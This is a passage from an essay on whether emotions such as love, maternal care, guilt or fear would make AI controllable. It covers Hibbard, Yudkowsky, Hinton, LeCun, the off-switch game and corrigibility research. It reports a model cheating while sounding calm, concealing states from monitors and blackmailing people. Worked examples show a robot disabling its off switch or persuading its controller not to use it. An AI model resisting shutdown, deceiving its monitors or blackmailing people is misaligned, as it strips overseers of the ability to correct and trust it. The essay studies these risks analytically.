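The second proposal is to avoid training models to hide these states. If developers penalise a model for sounding desperate, it may learn to sound calm while the "desperate" vector still affects its behaviour. The model's cheating in a composed tone shows that both can happen at once. Anthropic also worries that a model that learned to hide its states might become deceptive in other ways.

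Training against the vectors could cause a similar problem. *Opus 4.7 Part 3: Model Welfare* warns that a company that relies on emotion readings may start optimising the readings. A model might then learn to represent its predicament in a way the vectors don't pick up, and developers would lose a warning sign without removing the danger. Anthropic says it never used readings from its other monitoring tool, the one that revealed the concealment patterns, as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview.

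The third proposal is to choose training text with emotions in mind. Since models seem to get these patterns from human writing, Anthropic suggests including more examples of people who are resilient under pressure, and who are warm but keep appropriate boundaries. This is plausible, but the study did not test it. The results for Mythos Preview also suggest choosing these examples carefully. A character who stays relaxed whatever happens might teach a model to delete the files without any qualms, so it would be better to include people who notice that something is wrong, stop, and ask.

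## Whether emotions would make a machine easier to control

Choosing better characters for a model to imitate is a gentle way of shaping its emotions. Some researchers would go much further and make love, guilt or a mother's care a machine's main drive, because they think this would be safer than giving it orders.

Their proposals tend to mix two aims. One is a machine that wants good things for people, and the other is a controllable machine, which people can correct, redirect or shut down without resistance. Neither guarantees the other. A good guide dog is devoted to its owner but will refuse an order to walk out in front of a car. A power drill stops when you release the trigger but has no concern for your safety.

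### Happiness instead of laws

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued for emotional control in 2001 and 2002. He thought a person could know about 200 people well, while a machine running internet services might know billions and could then manipulate society in ways nobody would understand.

Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbid a robot to injure people and require it to obey them. Hibbard argued in *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design* that real laws of this kind would fail because the world is too complicated for a fixed set of rules. Expert systems, programs that try to reproduce intelligent judgement with such rules, fail for the same reason. Hibbard added that any set of laws contains ambiguities and conflicts that somebody has to interpret. The laws would not restrain machines that interpreted them for themselves, and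 the complexity of the cases would overwhelm human interpreters.

Hibbard wanted to train machines on human happiness instead:

1. Simple machines would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language.
2. Engineers would build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotion. Happy people would reinforce whatever a machine had done, and unhappy people would discourage it.
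3. The machine would learn to predict happiness a long way ahead, so that it would not please people today and make them miserable next year.
4. It would have no interests of its own, because Hibbard thought selfish machines would be very dangerous.

Hibbard himself saw a danger in having machines raise average happiness. If three people's happiness scores are 9, 9 and 2, the average is 6.7, and a machine designed to raise the average could get it to 9 by killing the third person. He therefore wanted machines to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children and attends most to whichever one needs it.

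He accepted that such a machine would develop some interests of its own, such as improving its predictions, to serve people better. He thought these interests would be safe because they would always be subordinate to human ones.

Hibbard's "emotions" are mostly rewards, which satisfy only the weak reading. His machine could "love" everyone without having a functional emotion.

### Tiny smiling faces

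Yudkowsky quoted Hibbard's 2001 proposal in a draft chapter he circulated in 2006, and asked whether a superintelligence built this way would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

Yudkowsky points out in *Magical Categories* that examples never settle how a learner will classify something new. Suppose a mouth can be curved up or not, moving or still, and made of flesh or something else. There are then eight kinds of mouth and 256 ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. If the trainers label five of the eight kinds, eight ways of sorting the other three still fit everything the machine has seen. With real photographs, the number of possibilities is far too large to write out. The machine's choice among them depends on how it learns, and may not be the one its trainers meant.

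He illustrates this with an old story, which he admits may not be true, about the US Army training a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network sorted the researchers' photographs perfectly, including ones it had not been trained on, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. The researchers' photographs of tanks had all been taken on cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise cloudy weather.

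Hibbard (2006) objected in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers* that he had never proposed using a network like the army's. He argued that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than people do, so a molecular smiley would certainly not fool it. He added that he had already replaced the proposal in 2004 with one in which two kinds of learning went on together. One process would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, and would be reinforced when the people it currently recognised agreed with it. The other would learn how to behave, using happiness as the reward.

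Yudkowsky (2006) replied the next day that the tank story described a general problem with learning from examples, not a fault in one network. He argued that a smarter machine would not reject its code because the result seemed foolish to us, since the machine "*is* the code". He also saw no relevant difference in the 2004 version. In *Magical Categories*, he joked that this version would lead a machine to mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms.

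Hibbard was right about recognition, since current models can easily tell a drawing of a smile from a happy person. But a machine that can make this distinction can still pursue whatever its training rewarded. OpenAI had a mild version of this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to ChatGPT that flattered users too much. The model could easily tell flattery from help, but flattery also pleased people. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said that one probable cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

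I would also give Hibbard's revision more credit than Yudkowsky does, because people could correct the machine when it misjudged their happiness.

 

The revision still fails if the machine can influence who counts as a person or what those people agree to, because it could then decide for itself whether its actions were acceptable.

Yudkowsky has another objection, which applies even if the machine recognizes smiles perfectly. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it seems to work well. Once it is powerful enough, it can wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Its programmers would frown, but their frowns would count for little against a vast number of smiles. Hibbard's machine responds to people only because their reactions are its reward, so their influence ends when it finds an easier way to get the reward.

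### Mothers and babies

Hinton took up the maternal idea at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He argued that any intelligent agent would soon adopt two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* that Hinton said people should therefore stop trying to dominate AI and instead give it "maternal instincts". He called a mother and her baby "the only model we have" of a more intelligent thing under the control of a less intelligent one.

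A baby has some influence over his mother because she loves him, but he can't overrule her or switch her off. In an interview for *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), Hinton said that a mother can't bear the sound of crying, that hormones reward her for being nice to the baby, and that she genuinely cares. She gets up at three in the morning to feed him, but she also straps him into a car seat, takes the scissors away, and holds him still for a vaccination while he screams.

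Hinton seems to accept this. TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes him as saying that we need AI mothers rather than assistants, because "you can't fire your mother". *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that he said in September 2026 that even a "very benevolent" superintelligence would often take control away from people to get things done. He proposes a machine that wants good things for people, and largely gives up on one that they can correct.

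His defence is that people will not be able to control much smarter machines anyway, so safety will depend on the machines not wanting to take over. He told Zhao that a kill switch would be useless because the machine could persuade whoever was in charge of it not to use it, for example by explaining that a shutdown would stop the electricity and starve the world.

This is a good argument for trying to make very powerful machines care about people, but it doesn't justify giving up control over machines that people can still stop, especially since nobody knows how to make machines care. Entrepreneur reports that Hinton did not know how to do it technically. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* quotes him calling the proposal "the best I can do here, so far" in a talk in Toronto.

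Other people object to the mother-and-baby model itself. zhangxinyue (2025) reports that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called it "the wrong way to frame it" and wanted AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection is to people living like babies, even if they are well cared for. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* cites the journalist Chelsea Conaboy, who argues that the science behind a maternal instinct is flimsy. If mothers learn much of their care through experience and social pressure, engineers cannot copy it by finding a single built-in drive. Because machines also learn, this is a less serious problem for the model than it sounds.

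A machine that mothered everybody would also have to choose between people who disagree, as a mother has to choose between her children when they want the same toy. Hinton thinks such disagreements make it impossible to align AI with human values in general, and he compares the task to drawing a line parallel to two lines at right angles to each other.

Hinton has become less sure that a machine's care for us would last. In 2025 he told Zhao that a maternal AI could rewrite its own code to stop caring about us, but "won't want to because it cares about us". Similarly, most mothers would refuse a pill that made them indifferent to their children. Landymore's *Nobel-Winning Computer Scientist Says AI Has Become Conscious* (2026) reports that in October 2026, at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife, Hinton still said we should make machines that "really care about us", or "we're toast".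 But he also questioned whether developers could create a protective drive that would survive once a machine could change its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), which cites the news agency EFE.

The earlier argument explains why a machine would not deliberately stop caring about people, but it does not rule out losing that care through a mistake in the new code or a series of rewrites that each seem unimportant at the time. A machine that protects its care from change will also protect a slightly wrong version just as firmly. An AI mother that thought people were happiest under sedation would see her developers' attempt to fix this as a threat to her children.

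### Dolphins, love, guilt and guardrails

Yann LeCun responded to Hinton in a LinkedIn post in August 2025, calling the idea a simplified version of his own plan. Under his plan, engineers would build machines that could act only to complete the goals people gave them, subject to guardrails. He said the two main guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy, along with many simpler ones, such as not running people over. He compared these guardrails to the instincts that evolution built into animals.

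LeCun's list at least includes both submission and empathy, but the two can conflict. A patient may beg a physiotherapy robot to stop a painful exercise that will help her walk later. Submission would require the robot to stop, but empathy might lead it to continue, so LeCun has to say which takes priority. Byrnes's complaint about LeCun's earlier design also applies here, because naming a social drive does not explain how to code it.

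Marsh reached a similar conclusion from biology. In her essay for Edge, she says that any machine with feelings would also need to care about others. She thinks such caring grew out of the brain circuitry that makes parents look after their young. Sharks lack it, but dolphins have it and sometimes protect human swimmers from sharks. She wants engineers to build "mechanical dolphins rather than sharks".

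Dolphins are a weaker model than she suggests. Bottlenose dolphins kill porpoises, males sometimes kill dolphin calves, and people can't order them to stop. Rescue stories are also a biased sample, because swimmers whom dolphins pushed away from shore are less likely to have survived to tell anyone. An animal can care deeply about its own group and still be dangerous to everyone else, so a caring machine would need to care about the right people.

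In *Friendly Superintelligent AI* (2017), the philosopher Michael Prinzing proposed the most direct solution, instructing the AI to love humanity. He wanted to avoid what writers on AI risk call perverse instantiation, in which a machine satisfies the words of its goal in a way nobody wanted. For example, a machine told to make people smile may wire their faces into smiles. An instruction to love people seems harder to satisfy perversely, because someone who loves you wants what is good for you and not just a sign of it, such as a smile.

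That is true of love at its best, but people also call it love when a husband reads his wife's messages or a father forbids his adult daughter to leave home. An instruction to love humanity works only if the machine chooses the right meaning and acts on it. A language model could probably explain the difference between love and possessiveness very well but, as with flattery, its explanation would not show which of the two its training had produced.

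Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, proposed building guilt into military robots as a number that rises when an attack does more harm to civilians or their property than the robot estimated beforehand. The number does not fall again during the mission. As it rises, the robot loses permission to use certain weapons, and it cannot use any once the number passes a maximum. The philosopher and literary scholar Kevin LaGrandeur discusses such proposals in *Emotion, Artificial Intelligence, and Ethics* (2015), as part of a wider effort to keep AI manageable as it becomes more powerful.

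The guilt in Arkin's design does not have to be felt. It works more like a circuit breaker than remorse, because it only takes away the robot's weapons, whereas a guilty person may apologise, make amends or lie awake at night. It also takes effect only after the robot has harmed someone unexpectedly and detected the harm, so it stays at zero if the robot's cameras miss a family in the next building.

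Still, Arkin's proposal has an advantage over love and maternal care because guilt makes the machine less powerful. A machine that is guilty in Arkin's sense has to stop shooting, while a loving machine that has made a mistake may try harder to help.

### A machine with no fear and a reason to stay on

The case against relying on emotion starts from the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a programmer could make a chess program play to lose instead of to win by putting a minus sign in front of its scores. The program would use the same search and be just as skilful at pursuing the opposite goal.

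Understanding others may not be enough to prevent cruelty, since people with psychopathy often know what others feel and are not much moved by it. Some philosophers reply that a truly intelligent being would see that cruelty is wrong and therefore avoid it. In the interview that Ma reports, Hinton also distinguishes understanding people from caring about them. He says a moderately intelligent AI told to reduce carbon dioxide might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people hadn't meant that. But he adds that, at present, even the smart one would mainly pursue its goal rather than our well-being.

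The thesis is only about what is possible. It means that kindness will not automatically come with intelligence, and that a machine can pursue a goal relentlessly without any feelings about it. Some goals may still be more likely than others, and a model that learns from human writing may pick up fairly human ones. The thesis is also compatible with building love into a machine, since love is one of the goals a machine could have.

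Such a machine may have a reason to resist being switched off. Suppose a delivery robot gets 10 points if it finishes a task and nothing if someone switches it off first, which has a 30 per cent chance of happening. It could disable the switch before starting, but it would lose 1 point for doing so.

- If it leaves the switch alone, it expects 0.7 × 10, or 7 points.
- If it disables the switch, it expects 10 − 1, or 9 points.

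So the robot disables the switch because it can't deliver anything when it is off. It does this without being afraid or placing any value on its own existence. Its interest in staying on comes entirely from a task that people gave it, yet that interest works against them. This casts doubt on Hibbard's assurance that a machine's interests will be safe if they come from its wish to serve people.

The calculation also undermines Marsh's claim that an unfeeling machine is harmless, though it does not show that every machine will behave like this. The robot has to know about the switch, be able to disable it, and plan far enough ahead to see the advantage. Disabling the switch is also worthwhile only if the chance of a shutdown is above 10 per cent. A good lock could raise the points lost by disabling it from 1 to 4. The robot would then leave the switch alone, because disabling it would earn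 6 points and leaving it alone would earn 7. But a more capable machine might find a method that loses fewer points, such as talking to the person in charge of the switch.

### What fear and care do to the sum

Now suppose engineers give the robot a fear of breaking down, so that it looks after itself. If it treats a shutdown as a kind of breakdown, being switched off scores, say, −5 instead of zero. Man and Damasio's vulnerable robots, which would have a stake in their own survival, could have this problem. The table compares this fear with two kinds of care.

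| What the robot values | Leaves the switch alone | Disables the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 7 | 9 |
| The task, and not breaking down | 5.5 | 9 |
| The task, which it thinks does people twice as much good | 14 | 19 |
| The task, and people's ability to stop it | 7 | 5 |

Fear increases the advantage of disabling the switch from 2 points to 3.5. It also gives a robot with no task a reason to fight its owners. Without fear, such a robot would lose a point by disabling its switch. A frightened one expects −1.5 points if it leaves the switch alone and −1 if it disables it.

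Whether an emotional state makes a machine easier to control depends on which outcomes it makes the machine avoid. An engineer could try to make a robot fear stairs but not shutdowns, and a fear of deceiving people might help with control. Claude blackmailed people more when it was less "nervous", but also when it was more "desperate".

Caring about people can also give a robot more reason to disable the switch. In the third row of the table, the robot is carrying medicine and cares about the patients who need it. The task is now worth 20 points, so the advantage of disabling the switch rises to 5. This robot is like the mother in Hinton's analogy, who won't let her baby stop the vaccination because she loves him. Only the robot in the fourth row leaves the switch alone, because it cares about people's ability to stop it and counts disabling the switch as a loss of 4 points on top of the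 usual cost.

Even that result depends on how large the loss is relative to the value of the task. If the task became worth 20 points and the loss stayed at 4, the robot would expect 15 points from disabling the switch and 14 from leaving it. So a robot that gives people's wishes only limited weight may disregard them when it thinks the stakes are high, which is when people are most likely to want to stop it.

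### A machine that is unsure what people want

People usually have a reason for switching a machine off, and the sums above leave out what a robot could infer from that. Suppose the owner of the first robot does it only when the delivery would do harm worth −10 points, perhaps because the parcel contains the wrong medicine. Leaving the switch alone is still worth 7. Disabling it is worth 7 − 3 − 1, or 3, because the robot would go ahead with the harmful deliveries, so a robot that understood the owner's reason would leave the switch working.

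Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues (2017) developed this idea in *The Off-Switch Game*. Their robot tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose a plan and let the person decide. Suppose the robot gives the plan a 60 per cent chance of being good, worth 10 points, and a 40 per cent chance of being bad, worth −10.

| The robot's choice | If the plan is good | If the plan is bad | Average |
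|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lets the person decide | 10 | 0 | 6 |

The robot does best by letting the person decide whether its plans go ahead, because the person allows the good ones and stops the bad ones. It can work this out without fear, guilt or affection, as long as its goal depends on what the person wants and it is unsure what that is.

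The result depends on several conditions, one of which is that the person knows better than the robot, at least most of the time. If the person decides wrongly in a fraction *e* of cases, letting them decide is worth 6 − 10*e*. This is better than acting at once only if *e* is below 40 per cent, which is the chance that the plan is bad. In this example, the robot should therefore defer only if the person would make mistakes less often than the robot would by going ahead.

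The robot's doubt may also shrink as it learns. If it becomes 95 per cent sure that its plans are good, it will defer only to someone who is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. A machine that knew far more than people would therefore be like Hinton's mother, who doesn't let the baby decide about vaccinations because she is sure and he is usually wrong.

Finally, the robot has to be unsure about the right things. Ryan Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that if designers give a robot mistaken beliefs about what people might want, it may ignore an order to shut down. If it is certain that everyone wants parcels as fast as possible, it will conclude that an owner who reaches for the switch is making a mistake. Waiting for permission also takes time, and a robot sometimes has to act at once, for example to catch a falling child.

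Affection by itself only gives a robot a reason to help. The off-switch game improves on this by giving the robot a reason to want correction, though it does not guarantee control.

### Putting control first

Designers can also try to stop a machine from weighing shutdown against its other goals. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal, September 2026). The draft requires a model to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

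A ranking differs from the 4-point loss in the table, which a valuable enough task can always outweigh. With a ranking, the robot first rules out every action that would interfere with human control, and only then compares tasks. It therefore never compares the 9 with the 7, and even a task worth a million points would make no difference.

Hibbard's objection to laws still has some force here. He was thinking of fixed rules that fail in unforeseen cases, and language models are much better than expert systems at applying a general rule to a new situation. But someone still has to decide what counts as interfering. A robot that honestly tells its owner that a shutdown would spoil a patient's medicine is giving useful information. If it says so every time the owner reaches for the switch, in whatever words are most likely to work, it is getting round the kill switch by persuasion, as Hinton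 described. Hibbard's question about where the safeguard is remains a good one when the machine itself interprets the rule.

Writing down a ranking also does not ensure that a machine will follow it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Training may produce a model that puts human control first, or one that does so only in situations like those in its training. People can test this by giving a model an important task and then trying to stop it, but a capable model may recognise the test.

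Another approach is to reward the robot for being switched off. If the delivery robot got 10 points for a shutdown, it would expect 10 points if it left the switch alone and 9 if it disabled the switch. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) examined ideas of this kind in *Corrigibility* and found that the reward is hard to get right. At 12 points, the robot would score more by being switched off than by delivering the parcel, and might frighten people into switching it off. At exactly 10, it would have no preference, so it would have no reason to tell anyone that the switch was broken.

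Ranking control first is risky because the people who control a machine may use it badly. Hibbard worried that companies would design machines to maximise profit and that armies would design them for war. A perfectly obedient machine would serve either purpose. This is the best reason for wanting care as well as control, and LeCun's two guardrails could supply both if submission ranked above empathy. The physiotherapy robot would then stop when the patient told it to, but it could still explain why she should carry on, and it would not start an exercise it expected to injure her.
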